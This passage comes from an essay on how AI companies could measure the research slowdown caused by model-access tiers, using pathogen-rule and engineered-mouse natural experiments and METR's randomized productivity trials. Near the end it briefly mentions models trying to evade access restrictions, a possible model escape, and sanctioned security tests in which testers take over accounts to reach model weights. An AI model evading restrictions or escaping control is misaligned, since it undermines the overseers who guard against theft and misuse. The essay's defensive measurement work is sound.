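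Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited collaboration between American and foreign authors, but in the study it grew for Ebola. It declined only in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, where rules about possession should have mattered least. The rules may have discouraged collaborations they didn't cover, or American laboratories with new money may have needed fewer foreign partners. Individual projects did suffer. Hensley had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, where an American soldier's body had gone for study.

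### Mice that academics could suddenly use

The mouse study avoids the problem of a funding surge because it compares similar materials in the same field. By the 1990s, biologists could engineer mice to imitate human diseases. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the main techniques. One produced Oncomice, which are prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue.

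According to *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), DuPont's terms required a university to report its experimental progress every year, accept limits on sharing mice with other researchers, and give DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial application. Very few universities signed. Researchers could get Oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier that ignored DuPont's patent, but risked a lawsuit. They could get Cre-lox mice only from colleagues, who often wanted co-authorship in return. Engineering a new mouse took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patent.

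In July 1998, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, reached an agreement with DuPont and the Jackson Laboratory about Cre-lox mice. A similar agreement on Oncomice followed a year later. Academics could now use both types of mice under a simple, free licence, and DuPont gave up its claims on their discoveries. Nothing changed for two other types of mice that were already freely available: knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene and whose patent the University of Utah never enforced, and mice with naturally occurring mutations.

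Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes conditions for one group and not for another, as an experimenter would. Each new mouse first appears in a scientific article, which later users of the mouse normally cite. Murray and colleagues therefore took 2,171 of these articles, published from 1987 to 1998, and counted their citations up to 2006. The agreements affected the mice in 130 of the articles, and the rest served as controls.

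The comparison works like this:

effect = (citations after ÷ citations before, affected mice) ÷ (citations after ÷ citations before, other mice).

Suppose yearly citations rise from 10 to 11.7 for an affected mouse and fall from 20 to 18 for a control. The effect is 1.17/0.9 = 1.3, a 30% increase. Without the control, the estimate would be only 17%. The team's statistical model also allows for each article's usual popularity, its age and the calendar year. It treats the year of each agreement and the year after it separately, because new experiments take time to publish.

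### What changed after the agreements

Yearly citations to the affected mice rose by 30% relative to the controls, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 47%, calculated from the standard error. The increase was 22% in the first three years after the two-year transition and 43% later, which suggests that researchers needed time to start new work.

Most of the growth in citations came from people and topics with no previous connection to the mouse. The table separates the citations by whether their senior author, institution, keywords or journal had appeared in earlier citations to that mouse.

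| Feature of the citing article | Change where the feature was new | Change where it was not new |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The changes for existing authors and keywords were small enough to be due to chance. Restricted access had therefore mainly kept out newcomers and new ideas, while established users seem to have worked around it.

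If opening access increased research with these mice by 30%, the restrictions had been preventing about 23% (1 − 1/1.3) of the research that would otherwise have taken place. For Cre-lox mice, which were harder to get, citations rose by 47%, so the restrictions had prevented about 32%. This figure is less certain because only 28 of the articles described Cre-lox mice.

The results also fit the view that a shortage of mice had held back exploratory research, while DuPont's claims to a share of commercial results had held back practical applications. The Cre-lox agreement more than doubled citations in basic research journals and left citations in applied journals unchanged. The Oncomouse agreement increased applied citations by 57% and had no clear effect on basic ones. Researchers could already get Oncomice, so the main change for them was that DuPont dropped its commercial claims.

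### What each design can detect

The mouse study can detect projects that restrictions kept researchers from starting, which a log of access requests would miss. Citations by biologists who first used Cre-lox mice after 1998 show that restrictions had been keeping people away. The pathogen study is less able to detect such projects, because new funding would have attracted newcomers anyway.

The mouse study also provides more convincing evidence that access caused the change. The mice already existed, so making them easier to get did not make them more useful. Murray and colleagues argue that researchers did not expect the agreements and so had little reason to postpone projects until afterwards. In the lecture slides *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports that the affected mice showed no significant trend apart from the effect of the agreements. Once the model allows for such a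 trend, the estimated increase starts at about 15% and grows by roughly 5% a year. The 15% figure is only weakly significant, but the pattern agrees with the main result.

However, the extra research with the affected mice may have replaced other research. Researchers deterred by the licences worked on something else before the agreements, and many presumably dropped that work when they switched. Average citation rates suggest that the affected mice gained roughly 500 citations a year at most, while the control mice received about 41,000 a year in total. If every extra citation had come from a project that would otherwise have used a control mouse, the controls would have lost only about 1% of their citations. The estimate of 30% would hardly change, even though total output had not risen. The study is therefore good evidence that access changes which research people do, but weaker evidence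 that it changes how much they do.

Output per dollar covers this gap in principle, since it includes everything a field publishes. But a routine paper counts the same as a new vaccine target, and the measure changes whenever funding does.

Neither study measures the harm that restrictions prevent. If the pathogen rules stopped one attack, that benefit could outweigh the loss of many papers, but a count of papers would not show it. Morse also mentions doubts about the benefit, since someone trained in microbiology could isolate many of these organisms from nature. DuPont's patents, by contrast, were meant to reward invention, and there is some evidence on whether opening access discouraged it. In the 2016 version of the mouse study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice.

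### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The pathogen rules base access on need and clearance, as do the access tiers that Stix and colleagues propose for AI companies. If an AI company cleared its staff as slowly as Hensley's laboratory did, the delays would mainly affect recent hires and people who move into safety research from elsewhere.

Like Cre-lox mice, model weights and activations are scarce research material that a few people control. Researchers without Cre-lox mice could often use knock-out mice, as AI researchers without the newest model can use an older one. They kept working but chose different questions, so a count of idle days would have missed most of the effect. The same could happen at an AI company that approves bundles of permissions for existing roles. The bundles would serve established interpretability researchers well but would not help an engineer on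 another team who has an unusual idea. DuPont's terms seem to have kept out that kind of person.

The size of the effects is much harder to transfer to frontier models. Murray and colleagues could study thousands of articles by researchers at many institutions, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and each chooses its own rules. A company could compare its own teams, but these share computing power and colleagues, so restricting one team may also slow the team it is compared with. Funding would also complicate the comparison, as it did with anthrax. If a company triples its spending on chips in the year it introduces access tiers, its output per dollar may fall sharply even if the tiers delay nobody.

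AI companies also leave much of their work unpublished. A failed training run can save colleagues months of work without producing a paper, and a company may keep a successful technique secret because it is valuable. Counting publications would favour teams that are free to publish, and could hide any slowdown that a restriction causes in secret work.

The greatest difference is how quickly AI models are superseded. The increase in mouse research was still growing more than five years after the agreements, and an anthrax bacterium is as useful to a scientist after a nine-month wait for clearance as it is today. Anthropic, by contrast, described a successor to Mythos Preview only two months after offering that model to outside organisations. A restriction on one model may therefore end before its effect on published work appears, and some models would no longer be the company's best by the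 end of a nine-month wait.

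## How a laboratory could measure the cost

An AI company can measure the effect of a restriction much faster than the anthrax and mouse studies could, because it controls access. It can randomly assign a model to some researchers or tasks and not others, then compare the results. METR has twice used random assignment to measure how AI tools affect programmers' productivity. The first trial has a good design for a company to copy, and the second shows how such a trial can go wrong.

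### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

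In one trial, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The 19% figure is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026, and worked on code they had known for an average of five years. But they misjudged how the tools affected their speed, which is still a good reason not to measure an access limit by asking researchers how much it slowed them.

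The forecasts improved the result considerably. On a simple comparison, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin flips had happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation leaves unexplained. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to 19%.

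The programmers used AI in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't use it in 16% of the recordings where it was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of permission to use AI, and an access tier also changes permission.

### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

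METR considers these estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to their reluctance.

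Suppose a programmer has seven tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten tasks by 47%, from 130 hours to 69. If the programmer submits only the first seven, the reduction measured in the trial is 10%. METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound.

A trial of an unreleased model would have a weaker form of the same bias, because researchers assigned to work without it would still have the previous model. The bias would grow with the gap between the two models, so the trial would underestimate the slowdown from restricting access most when it was largest. A company can limit the bias by drawing tasks from a team's existing work queue instead of asking for volunteers.

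### Log every request

The easiest first step is to log requests for access, starting at least two months before any new access tiers take effect to provide a baseline. Each entry should record the team, the permission requested, the times of the request and the decision, and the outcome. The log should also include withdrawn requests and automatic refusals.

A laboratory can easily underestimate the average wait by leaving out unanswered requests. Suppose a team makes ten requests. Eight are answered in two days, and two are still waiting after 20. The average for the answered requests is two days, but the average for all ten is at least (8 × 2 + 2 × 20)/10 = 5.6 days.

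The median wait can also understate delays for people who need several permissions. If nine approvals in ten take an hour and the tenth takes two weeks, the median is an hour, but a study that needs four approvals has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of at least one two-week wait. A company should therefore report the median, the slowest tenth of waits and the share of requests refused for each team.

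Researchers should also note what else was delaying the work, since a wait for approval can overlap with a wait for chips. The log records time spent waiting for approval, but not how much slower people work with a weaker model or which projects they never propose.

### Introduce the tiers in random order

A company can measure the total effect of a new access system by introducing it to one team at a time in random order, for example every three weeks. Teams still waiting for it serve as the comparison. If the typical time to a first result rises from 10 days to 13 in the restricted teams and from 10 to 11 in the others over the same weeks, the estimated effect is (13/10)/(11/10) ≈ 1.18, or an 18% slowdown.

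The company should estimate the effect separately for each team's first weeks under the tiers, when people are still rebuilding their tools, and for the period afterwards.

The number of teams limits what this design can prove. Three teams can start in only six orders, so even the most extreme result would have a one-in-six chance of arising by luck. Six teams can start in 720 orders, which lowers that chance to one in 720. A company with few teams could divide them into smaller groups, as long as the groups do not work too closely together.

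A staggered start also leaves some teams unrestricted for months, which is unacceptable if the danger is urgent. In that case, the company could restrict everyone at once and restore access in random order. OpenAI cleared its paused jobs one by one in the summer of 2026. If it had randomized the order of jobs with equal priority, it could have measured how much the pause slowed research without adding risk.

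### Assign models to tasks at random

A trial like METR's can measure how much of the loss comes from using a weaker model. Only researchers already cleared for the new model take part, so the trial gives no one new access. It covers ordinary, low-risk tasks, such as writing analysis code, and excludes research on the new model itself. Before each task, the researcher describes it and forecasts how long it will take with the previous model. A coin flip then decides whether they use that model or the new one.

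The programmers in METR's study always knew whether they could use AI. A company could hide which model each task was assigned by sending all tasks through the same interface without showing the model's name. Researchers may recognise the stronger model anyway, so the company should ask them at the end to guess which one they had. If they are right about half the time, their expectations probably did not affect the result.

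The result also depends on which tasks the trial includes. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that people do more of the tasks that a tool speeds up most. In its example, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day. When AI halves the time a code change takes, the engineer writes four documents and eight code changes in the same day.

| What the comparison measures | Gain from AI | Loss if AI is withdrawn |
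|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks | 33% | 25% |
| Value of the whole day's work | 41% | 29% |
| Time for the new tasks | 50% | 33% |

The middle row assumes that value is the square root of documents times code changes. The same arithmetic applies when the choice is between a new model and an older one. Using tasks that a team planned before it had the new model tends to underestimate the loss, and using tasks chosen with the new model in mind tends to overestimate it. A company could include both kinds, label them, and treat the two estimates as rough lower and upper bounds.

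### What to record

For research tasks, the most useful measure is the time to a first result. The team has to define that result before it starts, for instance as the first measurement that answers the study's question, whatever the answer is. Otherwise a restricted team could appear just as fast by settling for a weaker result. The team also needs to record both calendar days and hours of work, because some of METR's later participants could not say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while an agent ran. Reviewers who do not know which model a researcher used should also grade a sample of the work, since a weaker model could lower its quality without slowing it.

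For evaluation teams, the company should count the days between full access and the release decision. An evaluator who receives a model 15 working days before release but can't fine-tune it until the sixth day has ten working days left for any test that needs fine-tuning. The share of planned tests the team completed is also worth recording, in case the release date moves.

A laboratory can keep a register of projects that records which ones researchers abandon and why. Some of these projects would have failed even without the restriction. In METR's first trial, programmers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The laboratory therefore needs to check whether restricted teams abandon more projects than teams that are not yet restricted.

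The laboratory needs to report results separately for capability, alignment and evaluation teams, since a company-wide average could hide a large loss in a small team. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly suggests scoring AI systems separately on different types of task. It notes that some tasks matter more for safety research than for capabilities research, so these scores may show which field AI is helping more.

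### How many tasks a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to detect a 20% slowdown. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real slowdown of that size (the power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (the significance level). If each group contains n tasks and the logarithms of their completion times have a standard deviation σ, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The slowdown on the logarithmic scale, ln 1.2, must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

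n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / (ln 1.2)².

With σ = 0.8, which means that tasks commonly take less than half or more than twice the typical time, this becomes

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0332 ≈ 300 tasks in each group.

A ten-person alignment team that completes two suitable tasks per person each week would need 30 weeks to finish 600 tasks, and by then the company would probably have a newer model.

Comparing each person with themselves reduces the number of tasks needed, because it removes the variation that comes from some people being faster or choosing larger tasks. If those differences account for a quarter of the variance, it falls from 0.64 to 0.48 and the trial needs about 225 tasks per group. Forecasts may help more. The confidence interval in METR's first trial, from 2% to 39% longer, implies a remaining standard deviation of about 0.62, which would mean about 180 tasks per group. The two savings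 overlap, however, because Becker and colleagues found that once they had the forecasts, knowing who did a task explained little more of the variation. Research tasks that last weeks may also be harder to forecast than two-hour programming tasks.

The table shows the smallest slowdown that a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Tasks per group | Standard deviation 0.8 | Standard deviation 0.62 |
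|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60% | 44% |
| 80 | 42% | 32% |
| 180 | 27% | 20% |
| 300 | 20% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 8% |

In eight weeks, the ten-person team would complete 80 tasks per group, so even with forecasts the trial could reliably detect only a slowdown of about a third. That may be enough to measure the cost of losing access to a major new model. Under the earlier assumption that Mythos Preview gave an uplift of 4 and its predecessor 2.5, tasks would take 60% longer with the old model, and the trial would need 45 tasks per group to detect the difference. If the predecessor's uplift were 3.5, it would need about 560 tasks per group.

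Showing that restrictions slow one team more than another is much harder than measuring one team's slowdown, because it requires comparing two uncertain estimates. Detecting a 20% difference between the slowdowns of an alignment team and a pretraining team would take about 600 tasks in each of four groups, or 2,400 in all. A single company is therefore unlikely to settle whether safety teams are slowed more with one trial. It could combine results from several safety teams or successive models, and companies could pool their results if they used the same definitions.

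Assigning each person one model for the whole trial would avoid switching models between tasks, but it needs more data because one person's tasks resemble each other. Statisticians multiply the required number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between tasks done by the same person. With 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 2.9 times as many tasks, or about 870 per group. Introducing tiers in stages also needs more data, because it assigns whole teams.

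### What could distort the answer

*Colleagues share results.* A researcher without the new model can ask a colleague to run a prompt, or can reuse code that the model wrote for someone else. If sharing recovers a quarter of the model's benefit, a 20% slowdown shrinks to about 15%, and the trial needs nearly 1.8 times as many tasks to detect it. The colleague also loses time, which makes the unrestricted group look slower. Restricting whole teams reduces sharing but requires a larger sample. A company with permanent limits would also rely partly on sharing, so the smaller figure may be closer to the slowdown the policy would actually cause.

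Computing shortages can push the estimate in either direction. When every team is waiting for chips, losing access to the better model may not delay anyone. But if a restricted team runs fewer experiments, the others may get its chips and speed up. Suppose the restricted team's output falls by 10% and the others' rises by 5% as a result. Comparing the teams would show a fall of 1 − 0.9/1.05 ≈ 14%, although the company as a whole has lost less. Fixing each team's computing budget for the length of the trial would prevent this, and a record of queueing times would show whether a shortage of chips was limiting research.

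Companies also replace models during a study. A trial that compares two named models ends when either becomes obsolete, so it is better to define the groups as "newest model" and "previous model" and record which versions each task used. The result is then an average over several gaps between models, which differ in size. Tasks that begin under one model and end under another need a rule agreed in advance, such as counting them under the model they were randomly assigned.

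Staff have an interest in the result. Researchers who want their access back may work more slowly without it, or blame ordinary delays on the tiers. Security staff may prefer a low figure. Timestamps from the company's systems are harder to influence than personal estimates. The company could also publish its method before the trial starts and ask an outside organisation to analyse the results. METR, which has employee-like access at Anthropic, already has experience with such trials.

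*Projects never proposed* are the hardest loss to measure. A laboratory could ask randomly chosen researchers each month what they would do next with full access, then see which of those ideas they formally propose. The gap would exaggerate the loss, because people can list ideas freely when they don't have to carry them out. A more reliable approach, borrowed from the mouse study, is to count projects on new topics or by newcomers to a field, and check whether they become rarer as each team moves under the tiers.

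### Asking researchers anyway

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that no trial includes. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work with AI were only 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. METR reviewed seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

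METR advises AI companies to define the question carefully, ask about value, and survey managers or productivity researchers before individual contributors. According to METR, Anthropic's estimate of a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

METR also suggests a way to get more honest answers. Its respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but none of them had to. In a future survey, METR would like to remove some respondents' access for a month with some probability. A company could ask researchers how large a bonus they would want for giving up the new model for a month, then draw a random sum. If the sum was higher than a researcher's request, the company would pay it and remove their access. Researchers who exaggerated would risk missing a bonus they would have been happy to take. The answers would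 still reflect the model's value to the employee, which may differ from its value to the company.

### From slower tasks to slower research

As with Mythos Preview, a change in the speed of tasks changes the speed of research by less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, cites Ryan Greenblatt's proposal that the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If tasks take 20% longer and computing stays the same, research slows by 1 − (1/1.2)^0.55 ≈ 10%. With the exponent of 0.19 derived earlier from Anthropic's figures, it slows by 3%. A company should therefore publish the slowdown in tasks, which it can measure, separately from any estimate of lost progress.

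Code output is a convenient but rough measure of uplift, because companies already record it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, this increase implies an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. He assumes that the new code is as useful as the old and that AI speeds up nothing else. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

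By the same formula, a restriction that halved a team's code would reduce its research output by 1 − 0.5^0.5 ≈ 29%. But if the new model writes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, useful code falls only to 75% of its former level, and the loss is 13%. Kwa notes that in METR's first trial, programmers' finished work had 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, so the correction could be large.

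Output records also need a comparison group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls its estimates of engineering effort an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

A company's overall rate of progress is even less useful. Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one index of its models' capability and found that the index had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it treated as the point where the pace changed. An 8% slowdown from an access limit could not be detected in such data.

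### What a company could publish

A company could safely publish percentages and waiting times, because they reveal little about how it builds its models. For each type of team, it could report the median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth of requests. It could also report the share of requests refused, the estimated slowdown with its confidence interval, and the share of planned evaluations completed before each release. Finally, it could report how many projects researchers abandoned because of access limits, without naming the projects.

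If a company reports that one interpretability team made three fine-tuning requests in May, a competitor may guess what the team was working on. To reduce this risk, the company could combine any group that made fewer than ten requests with other groups, and publish the figures several months late. It should keep detailed approval times private, because an attacker could use them to learn which requests pass with little scrutiny.

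A laboratory can show outside reviewers evidence that it considers too sensitive to publish. Anthropic did this for its claim that human research, not AI assistance, explained Mythos Preview's unusual gains, giving external reviewers more of the supporting details than it made public. A reviewer of an access trial would need the raw log, the rule for choosing tasks and the list of exclusions, since a company could lower the estimated slowdown by leaving out the teams that slowed down most.

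### Setting the cost beside the harm prevented

Whether a 20% slowdown is worthwhile depends on what the limits prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company loses 1,000 researcher-days a year, worth $2 million, to access tiers, and that a stolen model or a serious escape would do $100 million of damage. The tiers are then worth their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of such an incident by more than 2 percentage points.

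Security tests provide more information than incident counts about whether the access tiers prevent harm. If a company has no serious incident in its first 12 months under the tiers, the monthly chance of one could still be as high as 22%, because at that rate about 5% of companies would get through a year without an incident (0.78¹² ≈ 5%). In a security test, testers could take over a randomly chosen employee's account, with permission, and try to reach the model weights, both in teams already under the tiers and in teams still waiting. If they succeed in 12 of 20 attempts without the tiers and 3 of 20 with them, the tiers have cut the success rate by three-quarters. Monitors can similarly count how often models try to evade restrictions at each level of access. Estimating the harm prevented from these figures still requires guessing how often real attackers take over an account.

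Limits can also cause harm, for instance when evaluators have too few days to find a dangerous failure. Valuing every lost researcher-day equally would hide this, since a lost week of alignment research may matter more to the public than a lost week of product work. The company could report lost days by type of team and let readers weigh them. It should also count damage to other organisations, such as Hugging Face in the July 2026 attack, because a company that counted only its own losses would set its limits too loosely.
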